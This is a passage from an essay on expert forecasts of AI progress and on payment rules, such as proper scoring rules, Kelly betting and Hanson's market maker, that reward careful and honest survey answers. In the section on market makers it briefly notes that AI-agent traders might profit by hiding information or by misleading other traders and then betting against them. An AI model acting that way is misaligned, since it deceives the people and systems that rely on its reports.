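Part of that slippage was reasonable. By 2022 the median dates for StarCraft, laundry and Angry Birds had arrived and AI hadn't succeeded at those tasks, so the dates had to move. The slippage is harder to excuse for language tasks. The date for essays moved from 2023 to 2025 just as language models were getting good at writing them, and a few minutes with the best models of the time would have been a useful check. This is some of the better evidence for the complaint about first impressions, although it doesn't show whether respondents didn't try or worked in another subfield and didn't know.

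### Which tasks AI has done since

Levermore classed 22 tasks as unmet. The table groups them by the median date forecast in 2016 and gives the latest assessment of each. "Unmet in 2023" doesn't account for later progress, and AI has probably done some of those tasks since, especially the ones involving language.

| Task unmet in February 2023 | Median date from 2016 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| High marks for a school history essay | 2023 | Done in 2023 |
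| Win the Putnam mathematics competition | 2051 | Feasible by 2026 |
| Prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2066 | Done by 2026 |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | Forecast too early |
| Beat the best StarCraft players; play Atari games well after 20 minutes' training | 2021 | Forecasts too early |
| Fold laundry; do telephone banking | 2022 | Forecasts too early |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2023 | Unmet in 2023 |
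| Recognise an object from one picture; beat Go champions with as little practice as they had | 2024–25 | Unmet in 2023 |
| Learn a language from subtitled films; read aloud like a human; play a random computer game; beat professionals at Atari; win a 5 km race; assemble any LEGO set; write a Top 40 song; write a convincing Taylor Swift song; work out the physics of a virtual world | 2026 | Unmet in 2023 |
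| Decode an unknown language | 2036 | Unmet in 2023 |
| Write a bestselling novel | 2046 | Unmet in 2023 |

The forecasts were much too late in mathematics. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, says the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had reached 94% by September 2026. Todd also says that AI seems to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, that month, and that it had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

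A system that can do this could surely win the Putnam, a competition for undergraduates, if a lab spent a year on it. The 2016 median forecast for winning the Putnam was 35 years, which was about 25 years too late. The median for publishable theorems was 50 years, about 40 years too late. Levermore's label for the theorem task includes generating the theorems as well as proving them, and solving famous problems that people have already posed shows only the ability to prove them, but the forecast was still much too late.

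By 2022 the experts had brought the two dates forward, to 2027 for the Putnam and 2037 for theorems, and the new Putnam date was a good one. Forecasts for the hardest problems were far less accurate. In December 2024, more than 1,000 ESPAI respondents estimated when AI would solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. Todd reports that their median estimate was about 2054, but AI seems to have solved such a problem 21 months after the survey.

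In robotics and games, by contrast, the researchers expected progress too early. They gave AI an even chance of folding laundry by about the start of 2022 and a 90% chance of reaching the Angry Birds milestone by 2022, but Alexander found that it had done neither by mid-2023. Levermore concluded that AI had advanced faster than the experts expected in text and coding, and slower in games and robotics.

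Respondents gave nine of the remaining tasks an even chance of being feasible by 2026. Scoring those nine carefully would test the survey better than the 2023 exercise did, because the result wouldn't depend on rounding. If the forecasts were well calibrated, about half of the nine should be feasible by now. Some later forecasts are also due soon. Grace and colleagues report that respondents in 2023 gave at least an even chance that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing site from scratch, write a song that passes for a popular musician's, and download and fine-tune a language model without help.

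### A tournament with prizes

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which differed from ESPAI in most of the ways that the survey's critics recommend. From June to October, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters made forecasts, explained them and tried to change each other's minds. They worked in teams and, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes, competed for cash prizes for accuracy. (For events too distant to check, the institute used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other forecasters' answers.)

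Of the 172 questions, 38 have resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group assigned to what happened in AI.

| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 25% | 7.2% |
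| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the mathematical olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

All four errors were in the same direction, and the superforecasters' errors were larger. A few surprises are normal when people give honest probabilities, but an average probability of 9.7% for the four outcomes is low. All four outcomes depended on the same advances in language models, though, so the errors are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones.

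Participants were too optimistic about some technologies other than AI. Superforecasters' median forecast was that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts' was $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Participants also expected machines to remove at least 30 times more carbon dioxide from the air than was actually removed. Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts working in their own field were about equally accurate.

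A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the study's median participant. But individual participants were less accurate than two mechanical rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. This gave weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule.

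### The expert panel

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has surveyed the same experts, superforecasters and members of the public about AI since 2025. Participants also explain their reasoning in writing, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) analyses 1.7 million words of these explanations. LEAP requires much more effort than ESPAI, but the panel has still predicted slower progress than occurred on most of the AI questions resolved so far.

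The panel's mathematics forecast was better than the ESPAI one. In August and September 2025, 277 experts answered LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), which asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. Their median forecasts were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. This target was easier to meet than the one in the ESPAI question because substantial help counted, and the panel answered eight months later. Todd, who had joined the panel and was more optimistic than most members on other questions, gave 7% by the end of 2027.

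AI progress in coding was faster still. In November and December 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, about five years earlier than the panel expected, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. That score represents only five problems out of 15, so luck could account for some of the jump.

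Even forecasts for a few months ahead underestimated the pace of progress. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the software tasks that an AI can complete 80% of the time, based on how many hours they take a human expert. When the panel's eighth survey opened on April 20, 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. Experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours, and superforecasters' was 3.5 hours. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

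Todd lists further misses. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Most panelists thought that people would use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. But most forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there haven't been any.

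Some people predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described AI systems rapidly taking over AI research. Two of its writers, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), checked it against 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. They had put far more work into their forecast than any survey respondent had. Although it was too fast, it was closer than most of the panel's forecasts about benchmarks.

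### Did time and money help?

If careless answers were the main reason for poor forecasts, the tournament and the panel should have done clearly better than ESPAI, but it's hard to find an advantage that large. The tournament and the 2022 ESPAI took place in the same summer, and both included a question about a mathematics competition. ESPAI respondents gave AI an even chance of matching the best Putnam entrants by 2027. In the tournament, which offered prizes and allowed months of discussion, the experts gave a probability of 8.6% to what happened at the olympiad in 2025, and the superforecasters gave it 2.3%. The comparison is imperfect because the deadlines and competitions differ and ESPAI asked only what was feasible, but ESPAI's quick answers look no worse than the tournament's.

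A survey of 421 people about AI progress in 2025 also poses a problem for the critics. The website AI Digest recruited most respondents through social media and its newsletter, and anyone could take part. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with what happened.

| Measure | Starting value shown | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
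| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecasters did well on benchmarks, but they had several advantages over ESPAI respondents. They looked only a year ahead, the questionnaire gave them a recent score to start from, and many followed AI closely enough to subscribe to a newsletter about it. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, and people who expect rapid progress were likely to do well in a year when progress was fast. The questionnaire's starting figure for revenue was out of date, and they underestimated revenue by almost half.

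These comparisons don't isolate the effect of payment, because the people, questions, deadlines and information differed along with the rewards. They do show that forecasters can share a large error about AI even with prizes and long discussion, and that a quick survey can do well when the question is close to what respondents know. Several of the better forecasts came from people who extended a recent trend. Todd attributes his own early misses partly to doubting that the faster progress since 2024 would continue, and it is unclear whether more thought would have corrected that mistake.

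### From the next year to the next decades

People who use ESPAI mostly care about HLMI and other distant events. In the tournament, the forecasters with the best short-range records didn't agree about such events, so there was no shared view for everyone else to follow. The institute found correlations close to zero between short-range accuracy and beliefs about the risk of various catastrophes by 2100. The AI Digest survey gave a similar result for dates. People who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate about 2025 as people who expected it later, who had a slight and statistically insignificant advantage.

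One possible explanation is that two people can agree on how fast test scores will rise but disagree about how relevant the tests are to running a company or nursing a patient. A few dozen resolved questions are also too few to rank forecasters reliably, so the correlations could be low even if skill did carry over. The tournament's next batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

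The panel's long-range dates have not converged on the ESPAI ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Without that assumption, someone who held all the median expert's views would give AGI a 50% chance of arriving by a later date, between 2050 and 2065.

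HLMI is a harder target, because it includes physical work and has to be cheaper than people, yet more than a year earlier ESPAI respondents had put it at 2042. Part of the difference may come from the panel's wording, since it could take some years for most panelists to agree that AGI has arrived. But this is another case in which two informed groups give dates that seem to be in the wrong order.

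The ESPAI dates for HLMI have not followed Platt's law. Had the forecast stayed 45 years away, its date would have moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2069 in 2024. Instead, as Portfolio points out, the distance shrank from 45 years to 18. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) leaves open whether the shift to earlier dates reflects real updating or the old habit of putting AGI 15 to 25 years away. The latest distance is within that range, so the next two or three rounds should help answer this. If respondents still put HLMI about 18 years away in 2030, habit will be the better explanation.

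Experts have often underestimated AI lately, but their record on individual tasks doesn't support simply moving their HLMI date earlier. HLMI requires machines to do every task, so its date depends on the abilities machines acquire last. The experts' worst underestimates were in mathematics and language, while their forecasts for laundry and other work with objects were too early.

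## Payment rules that reward careful and honest answers

The tournament and the panel differed from ESPAI in too many ways to isolate the effect of payment. But economists and statisticians have worked out what behavior different payment rules encourage, and how large the incentive is in dollars. A survey can ensure that honest answers earn respondents the most at almost no cost, but paying them enough to think carefully is expensive.

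### What the $50 paid for

In the 2023 pilot, AI Impacts offered $50 to 1,003 randomly chosen people and nothing to another 1,003. After four days, it decided based on the response rates to pay everyone, including those it had first offered nothing.

The pilot measured only whether people replied, not how much thought they gave their answers. If anything, a flat payment rewards speed, since a researcher who finished in five minutes earned $50 at a rate of $600 an hour, while one who spent an hour earned the same $50.

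Economists model this as a buyer paying for information from a seller whose effort the buyer can't see. Lehmann (2024) points out in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* that a seller who cares only about money will make no effort under a flat payment, even when the task requires very little. The seller also has no financial reason to lie, since every answer earns the same. Real respondents have other motives too, so the model implies only that the $50 won't make them think more.

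AI Impacts spent about $100,000 on the payments to reduce the bias that arises when some kinds of people don't reply, not to make respondents think harder. Katja Grace has suggested paying some respondents much more than $50 to measure how much of that bias remains. That would be another test of participation, because the larger payment would also be the same whatever people answered.

### A formula that makes honesty pay

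To pay for accuracy, the organisers need a formula that turns a stated probability and an outcome into a sum of money. The obvious formula rewards exaggeration. Suppose they pay $50, minus $50 times the distance between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). A researcher who believes the chance is 70% and says so gets $35 if the event happens and $15 if it doesn't, or $29 on average. If the same researcher says 100%, the payment is $50 or nothing, which averages $35. Anyone who thinks the event is more likely than not earns the most on average by claiming to be certain it will happen.

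Squaring the distance solves the problem. Let B be the largest possible bonus, x the stated probability and o the outcome:

Payment = B × [1 − (x − o)²]

This is the bonus multiplied by one minus the Brier score for a single question. If the respondent really believes the probability is p, the expected payment is

p × B[1 − (1 − x)²] + (1 − p) × B[1 − x²]

and multiplying out and rearranging gives

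B[1 − p(1 − p)] − B(p − x)²

The first part doesn't depend on x, so the respondent's answer can't change it. The second part is the cost of writing something other than the belief, which is zero when x equals p and grows with the square of the gap between them. The table shows the average payment under both formulas for someone who believes 70%, with a maximum bonus of $50.

| Stated probability | Distance formula | Squared formula |
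|---|---|---|
| 50% | $25.00 | $37.50 |
| 70% | $29.00 | $39.50 |
| 90% | $33.00 | $37.50 |
| 100% | $35.00 | $35.00 |

A payment formula is a proper scoring rule if people maximise their expected payment by stating what they truly believe. It is strictly proper if every other answer gives a lower expected payment, as with the squared formula. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, say such rules are meant to encourage forecasters to be careful and honest. They also warn against rules that look appealing but aren't proper, like the distance formula.

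Glenn Brier proposed the squared formula, or quadratic rule, in 1950. In 1952, the statistician I. J. Good proposed the logarithmic rule, which pays according to the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), researchers in the 1970s developed such rules into a general method for assessing forecasts in meteorology, economics and psychology.

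Under the quadratic rule, saying 40% when you believe 60% costs the same as saying 60% when you believe 40%, and nobody can lose more than the bonus. Under the logarithmic rule, someone who says 0% loses an unlimited amount if the event happens. Many ESPAI respondents answered exactly 0% or 100%, so the quadratic rule is safer for paying them directly.

A prize for the most accurate respondent is a popular alternative, but it isn't proper, because it rewards people for standing out. Suppose 100 people all believe that an event has a 30% chance. If they all say 30%, they tie and each gets a hundredth of the prize. If one of them says 0% instead, that person has a 70% chance of winning the whole prize.

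The quadratic rule suits only the half of the ESPAI sample who give probabilities for fixed dates. Gneiting and Raftery also discuss other proper rules that suit people who give the year by which they see a 50% chance. But the organisers can usually apply these only once they know the year in which the event happened, so they might have to wait much longer to pay.

### The price of a minute's thought

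Someone who already has a belief can type it as quickly as any other number, so even a tiny loss from misstating it is enough reason to report it honestly. Thinking takes time, however, and the same formula can be used to calculate how much thinking a bonus will motivate.

Suppose a researcher's first guess is 30%, but a little thought would change it to 50%. If the maximum bonus is $50, submitting the first guess loses an average of 50 × 0.2² = $2, calculated using the 50% estimate. That $2 pays for 72 seconds of thought if the researcher values time at $100 an hour, or 38 seconds at nearly $190 an hour, the rate ESPAI's flat payment works out to.

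The gain from thinking about an answer is proportional to the bonus and to the square of the gap between the respondent's first guess and considered view. It shrinks when the organisers pay for only one of many answers, a common way to limit the cost of a long questionnaire. An ESPAI respondent who gets the occupation questions and four narrower tasks enters 30 numbers. The table shows how much the respondent gains by thinking about one of them, and how much time that covers at $100 an hour.

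| Largest bonus and number of answers paid | Gap of 0.1 | Gap of 0.2 | Gap of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50, every answer | $0.50 (18 seconds) | $2 (72 seconds) | $8 (nearly 5 minutes) |
| $500, every answer | $5 (3 minutes) | $20 (12 minutes) | $80 (48 minutes) |
| $50, one answer in 30 | 2 cents (0.6 seconds) | 7 cents (2.4 seconds) | 27 cents (9.6 seconds) |

Honest answers still maximise respondents' expected payment if a survey pays for only one answer in 30. Lehmann notes that a proper rule stays proper when there is only some chance that the organisers will score the answer, because this multiplies every possible payment by the same constant. But it also divides the expected reward for thinking by 30. A survey with this design could truthfully tell respondents that honesty maximises their expected payment while giving them almost no financial reason to think carefully.

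The figures in the table are also optimistic, because people don't know how far thinking will move their answer until they have done it. If thinking is equally likely to move the answer by 0.2 or not at all, the expected gain from a $50 bonus is $1.

With a gap of 0.2 and time worth $100 an hour, the largest bonus would have to be about $417 to pay for ten minutes of thought about one question. Much of that money would not reward thought, because anyone who writes 50% gets three-quarters of the bonus whatever happens. With 2,778 respondents, the organisers would owe about $868,000 for that question even if everyone wrote 50%. If they paid for only one answer in 30, the largest bonus would have to be $12,500, and a respondent who wrote 50% throughout would collect $9,375.

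The quadratic rule is particularly weak for small probabilities. With a $50 bonus, a respondent who would lower an answer from 5% to 0.1% after more thought can expect to earn only 12 cents extra, or about four seconds' pay. Yet the difference between a chance of one in 20 and one in 1,000 matters a great deal to someone deciding how to prepare for a disaster.

These calculations assume that money is researchers' only reason to think carefully, and that more thought would lead to a better answer. If researchers lack the evidence, a bigger bonus won't help.

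### Giving each respondent $100 to allocate

The commenter on Zvi Mowshowitz's post wanted to give each respondent $100 to divide among the questions. The organisers must then decide how much to pay for each dollar bet on a correct answer. The simplest way is to sell contracts that pay $1 if they win, as in a prediction market, but at fixed prices. Suppose one respondent is offered these three contracts.

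| AI can do this by the end of 2030 | Price | Respondent's belief | Expected return on $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well as a shop employee | 40 cents | 60% | $150 |
| Install the wiring in a new house | 10 cents | 20% | $200 |
| Build a payment-processing site | 80 cents | 90% | $112.50 |

A respondent who wants the most money on average puts all $100 on the wiring, which returns an average of $200, compared with about $154 from dividing the money equally among the three. The respondent therefore stakes everything on an event they think is unlikely and nothing on the one they are surest about.

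The organisers learn very little from this. They can see that the respondent found the wiring contract the best bargain, but any belief above 15% would have led to the same choice, and they can't work out that threshold without knowing the other two beliefs. If respondents may keep money they don't bet, the organisers can conclude that the respondent gives the wiring more than a 10% chance. They get no probability for the laundry or the website.

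*A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956) describes a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. He should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected return. A respondent with a single $100 budget is in much the same position.

Kelly was more interested in a gambler who reinvests everything and wants the money to grow as fast as possible over many bets. That gambler should maximise the expected logarithm of the money, which leads to a very different allocation. Suppose a respondent is asked when AI will first be able to fold laundry, and can divide $100 among three answers, exactly one of which will be right.

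| Answer | Belief | Price of a $1 contract | Stake | Payout if right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2028 | 50% | 25 cents | $50 | $200 |
| From 2029 to 2031 | 30% | 25 cents | $30 | $120 |
| Later or never | 20% | 50 cents | $20 | $40 |

The stakes match the beliefs, and the prices don't affect them. If the stakes are s₁, s₂ and s₃, the expected logarithm of the payout is

0.5 ln(s₁/0.25) + 0.3 ln(s₂/0.25) + 0.2 ln(s₃/0.50)

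The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, so the prices only add a constant that the respondent can't change. Putting a little more money on an answer raises the total in proportion to the respondent's belief in that answer divided by the stake already on it. At the best split, this ratio is the same for every answer, because otherwise the respondent could gain by moving money from one to another. Here the ratio is 0.01 for all three answers. Someone who wanted the most money on average would instead put all $100 on the earliest date.

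If respondents behaved like Kelly's reinvesting gambler, their stakes would reveal their probabilities, but they would have to treat the $100 as all the money they had. Someone with $100,000 in the bank won't do that, even if their satisfaction rises with the logarithm of wealth. The gamble is tiny compared with their total wealth, so they would also put the full $100 on the earliest date.

The result also requires that only one answer can be right, which isn't true of separate questions. AI could learn to fold laundry, wire a house and build the website, all by 2030. The beliefs in the earlier example add up to 170%, so no division of $100 can match them.

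The stake also depends on how far the respondent's belief exceeds the contract's price. If a contract costs c and is the only bet available, the reinvesting gambler with belief p stakes a fraction (p − c)/(1 − c) of the money and keeps the rest. With $100 and a belief of 60%, that means staking $33 at a price of 40 cents, $20 at 50 cents and nothing at 60 cents. A shared budget is a further problem because the bets compete for it. At even odds, beliefs of 90% and 95% would call for stakes of $80 and $90 out of the same $100.

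The organisers could avoid setting prices by pooling the stakes on each question and sharing them among the people who were right, as racetracks do. Respondents would then have to guess how everyone else was betting, which would make their allocations even harder to interpret.

### A separate budget for each question

The simplest fix is to divide the money in advance. With ten questions, each could have a maximum bonus of $10 under the quadratic rule. The answer to one question then doesn't affect the bonus for any other, and the organisers get an honest probability for each. But with a gap of 0.2, the reward for thinking is only 40 cents per question, which pays for about 14 seconds at $100 an hour.

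Organisers who like the betting format could keep it. For each question, respondents would divide a budget between "yes" and "no", and their payment would depend on the logarithm of the share they put on the correct answer. This is equivalent to the logarithmic scoring rule. Even respondents who only wanted the most money on average would divide the budget in proportion to how likely they thought each answer was, because the payment rule includes the logarithm that would otherwise have to come from their attitude to risk.

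Fixed budgets remove the choice that made the $100 proposal attractive. Letting respondents decide how much of the $100 bonus to attach to each question would restore that choice. They would still answer honestly, but they would choose the questions they found easiest. An honest respondent expects to receive a fraction 1 − p(1 − p) of each dollar attached to a question, which is 91 cents for the website at 90%, 84 cents for the wiring at 20% and 76 cents for the laundry at 60%. The respondent would therefore put all the money on the website, even if everybody else was just as sure about it. To find out where respondents know something that others don't, a survey has to pay them according to how much they improve an existing forecast.

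### Hanson's market maker

The economist Robin Hanson designed a payment of this kind, which he calls a market scoring rule. As described by Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, the system always displays a current probability, which anyone can change. When the outcome is known, each person receives the score of the probability they left, minus the score of the one they found. The logarithmic version pays

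b × ln(new probability / old probability)

where the probabilities are those of whatever happened, and b is a sum that the sponsor chooses.

Suppose b is $100 and the displayed chance that AI can fold laundry by the end of 2030 is 30%. A researcher who thinks the chance is 50% can change the displayed figure to any number. The table shows three possibilities.

| New probability | If it happens | If it doesn't | Average, given a belief of 50% |
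|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | gains $28.77 | loses $15.42 | $6.68 |
| 50% | gains $51.08 | loses $33.65 | $8.72 |
| 60% | gains $69.31 | loses $55.96 | $6.68 |

The researcher does best by moving the probability to 50%, which is what they believe. This is the same as buying about 85 contracts for $33.65 in total from an automated dealer, or market maker, that raises its price from 30 to 50 cents as the researcher buys. If AI learns to fold laundry in time, the contracts pay about $85, a profit of $51.08.

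Suppose a second researcher, who believes 40%, lowers the probability from 50% to 40%. They lose $22.31 if the event happens and gain $18.23 if it doesn't. The sponsor's total cost is the same as if one person had moved the probability from 30% to 40%, because the steps in between cancel out.

The sponsor's cost is therefore limited however many people take part. A sponsor who believes the probability is 30% and starts the market there expects to lose at most $61 when b is $100. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) shows that the expected loss reaches this maximum if the traders end up certain of the right answer.

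Split among 2,778 respondents, $61 is about two cents each, which is too little to encourage much thought. Setting b at $10,000 raises the expected maximum to about $6,100, or $2.20 each. That is close to what a respondent gains by thinking in the example with a $50 quadratic bonus, but that bonus would cost the organisers at least $104,000 for the same number of people. The market maker costs much less because it pays nothing to respondents who leave the probability unchanged.

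But most of the money would go to those who first moved the probability in the right direction. Late respondents who agreed with the displayed number would earn nothing, however much work they had done to reach that view. They might also just copy the number.

The sponsor also has to match b to the respondents' budgets. If b is $100, one person who can lose at most $100 could push the probability from 30% to 74%, but only to 30.7% if b is $10,000. A larger b limits the damage a single careless respondent could do, but it also limits the influence of a well-informed one.

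An automated dealer is especially useful when there are many questions and few people interested in each. In an ordinary market, a person who knows something about robot electricians can't trade unless somebody else will take the other side of the bet. Others may sensibly refuse, since anyone eager to bet with them may know more than they do. The dealer always offers a price, and because the sponsor provides money, a well-informed trader can expect to profit even if no other trader loses.

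The dealer can also prevent some of the inconsistencies in ESPAI. If traders bet on separate periods, such as 2027 to 2030 and 2031 to 2035, the system adds up the probabilities to get the chance that a milestone is reached by each date. That chance can't fall as the date gets later, so the impossible answers that 206 people gave in 2023 couldn't occur. Traders can also bet on one event assuming another, for example on whether machines will replace truck drivers by 2035 if they can fold laundry by 2030. Hanson proves that with the logarithmic rule, such a bet doesn't change the probability of the laundry milestone. But keeping a large web of linked questions consistent can require an enormous amount of computation.

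*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), which uses the logarithmic rule with AI systems as the traders, notes that a trader is guaranteed to move the price to their honest belief only if they don't mind risk and ignore later rounds. Someone who can trade again later might do better by hiding information, or by misleading others and then betting against them. Giving each respondent a single turn would remove that incentive.

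A larger drawback for ESPAI is that a market produces only one number for each question. Grace wants the survey to record what researchers believe, but the final price doesn't show how many of them are worried or how much they disagree. The organisers could ask each person for a probability before showing them the market's current one, but they would need a separate scoring rule to pay for that answer.

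### Where respondents think they know most

The best part of the $100 proposal is that respondents would choose their questions instead of getting them at random. Hanson argues that traders in a market concentrate on the subjects they think they know best, and that those who are wrong about their expertise lose money. The organisers don't have to decide beforehand who is an expert on what.

Organisers can learn from which forecasts people choose to bet on, even when the sums are too small to pay for much thought. If many robotics researchers spend their budgets lowering the probability of an early robot electrician, that suggests people in the field think the displayed probability is too high. But overconfident people also choose to bet, and they won't learn much before the next survey from a small loss several years later.

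Letting respondents choose their own tasks would also make the answers less representative. With random assignment, a fair cross-section of the respondents answers each task. If people choose, answers could change between two rounds because opinions changed or because different people answered. A simpler compromise would be to keep the random questions and add one that each respondent picks, or to ask people which of their answers they are most confident in. Respondents would still risk nothing by claiming confidence, but the random questions would remain comparable with earlier rounds.

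### Risk and outside interests

Everything so far assumes that people want the highest average payment, regardless of risk. With a $50 quadratic bonus, a respondent who believes and reports 80% gets $48 if the event happens and $18 if it doesn't, which averages $42 by their own estimate. Reporting 50% guarantees $37.50. Some people will reduce their risk by reporting a number between 50% and 80%. Someone who valued the bonus by its logarithm, and ignored all other wealth, would report about 70%.

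Paying in lottery tickets keeps risk aversion from distorting answers. Instead of $48 or $18, the respondent gets a 96% or a 36% chance of winning $50. The only possible results are $50 or nothing, so however much someone dislikes risk, they do best by maximising their chance of winning, which they do by answering honestly. However, adding a lottery to a scoring rule makes it harder to explain. Hanson thinks risk aversion isn't usually a big problem for scoring rules in practice.

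A more awkward problem for AI researchers is that an extra dollar may be worth more to them in some futures than in others. Suppose a researcher owns shares in an AI company and will be rich if progress is fast, so an extra dollar would be worth half as much to them in that future. They then have a reason to care more about earning the bonus if progress is slow. If they believe there is a 60% chance of fast progress, they do best by saying 43%, which is (0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4). Another researcher with the same belief may expect to lose their job to automation if progress is fast, which would make an extra dollar worth twice as much to them in that future. That researcher does best by saying 75%, using the bonus as a kind of insurance.

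Lottery tickets don't correct for this, because winning $50 is still worth more in one future than in the other. Hanson explains that, in theory, an analyst can't use people's choices to separate what they believe from how much they value money in different circumstances without making further assumptions. He adds that simple scoring rules have still produced useful probabilities in weather forecasting, economic forecasting and risk analysis. But many AI researchers have their careers and some of their wealth tied to the events in the survey, whereas a weather forecaster's savings seldom depend on whether it rains.

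Respondents may also care about how others use the results. Suppose a researcher wants stricter regulation and thinks that reporting a higher probability of disaster, or an earlier date for HLMI, would help bring it about. With a $50 bonus, exaggerating by 20 percentage points costs the researcher $2 on average. Someone who wants to reassure the public can understate the risk by as much for the same $2. Lehmann notes that experts who care about the final decision need different incentives from experts who care only about their pay. One respondent among thousands has little effect on an average, which limits the temptation, but a group with a shared aim could influence a headline at little cost.

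### Legal limits and disputed outcomes

When Hanson introduced his market maker in 2003, he thought gambling laws were probably the main obstacle to information markets with real money. Regulators allowed some speculation for insurance, hedging business risks and entertainment at sporting events, but none had the job of approving markets meant to collect information. Respondents wouldn't have to risk their own money if organisers paid a bonus that can't fall below zero or provided a $100 stake. Either design would look less like gambling, but organisers would still need legal advice for each country where respondents live.

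Even the flat payment caused practical problems. Grace and colleagues report that some respondents couldn't receive rewards through the payment service, and that in some countries the only option was a donation to charity. Payment for accuracy would also require paying people different amounts after a wait of several years, by which time many of their email addresses would have stopped working.

The organisers would also have to decide which forecasts were right, in a way that respondents judged wrong would accept. Outsiders can seldom check what a leading lab could do within a year, and Levermore's verdicts on the 2016 forecasts drew objections even with no money at stake. With a $50 bonus, a respondent who had said 90% would get $49.50 if the judge decided that AI could do the task and $9.50 if not, a $40 difference that might lead to a dispute.

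Unclear criteria also affect the answers themselves, because a proper scoring rule rewards people for predicting the judge's verdict. Suppose a researcher thinks there is an 80% chance that AI will be able to do a task, but only a 75% chance that the judge will recognise this if it happens. The answer with the best expected score is then 60%, and readers would underestimate the researcher's confidence in the technology.

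More precise questions would help, such as whether a named AI system will reach a certain score on a public test by a certain date. But AI Impacts has kept its wording almost unchanged since 2016 so that it can compare survey rounds, and new questions would prevent that comparison. A test score is also a poor substitute for what many readers want to know.

Hanson's projects came close to this design but didn't test it on AI researchers. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, funded two of them. *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Hanson, Twardy and colleagues, 2013) describes the first, DAGGRE, which ran from September 2011 to May 2013 and had about 300 users a month forecasting foreign events. DAGGRE paid its users, but not for performance. Its successor, SciCast, was planned to cover about 1,000 science and technology questions at a time, with around 3,000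 unpaid users a month. Neither project could show whether paying for accuracy improves researchers' forecasts, and nor could the ESPAI pilot, which compared a flat payment with none.

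## Paying for answers about events that cannot be checked in time

A bonus for accuracy motivates people only if they can expect to receive it. Someone who answered the HLMI question in 2023 may have to wait until 2047 or later to find out how accurate they were. At 5% interest, a $50 bonus due in 2047 was worth about $15.50 in 2023, and the $2 reward for careful thought in the earlier example was worth 62 cents. For FAOL, the bonus would be due in 2116, so it would go to the respondent's heirs, and the whole $50 was worth about 53 cents in 2023.

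Questions about extinction have a worse problem than delay, because nobody could collect a payment if extinction happened. Lehmann gives the analogy of a firm that asks how likely it is to go bankrupt next quarter and promises to pay for accuracy afterwards. A bankrupt firm can't pay, so the respondent does best by saying zero, whatever they believe. Likewise, under a $50 quadratic bonus, a researcher who believes that extinction has a 10% chance would get $49.50 for saying so if humanity survives, but $50 for saying 0%. The honest answer would earn more only if humanity went extinct, when the researcher couldn't collect the money.

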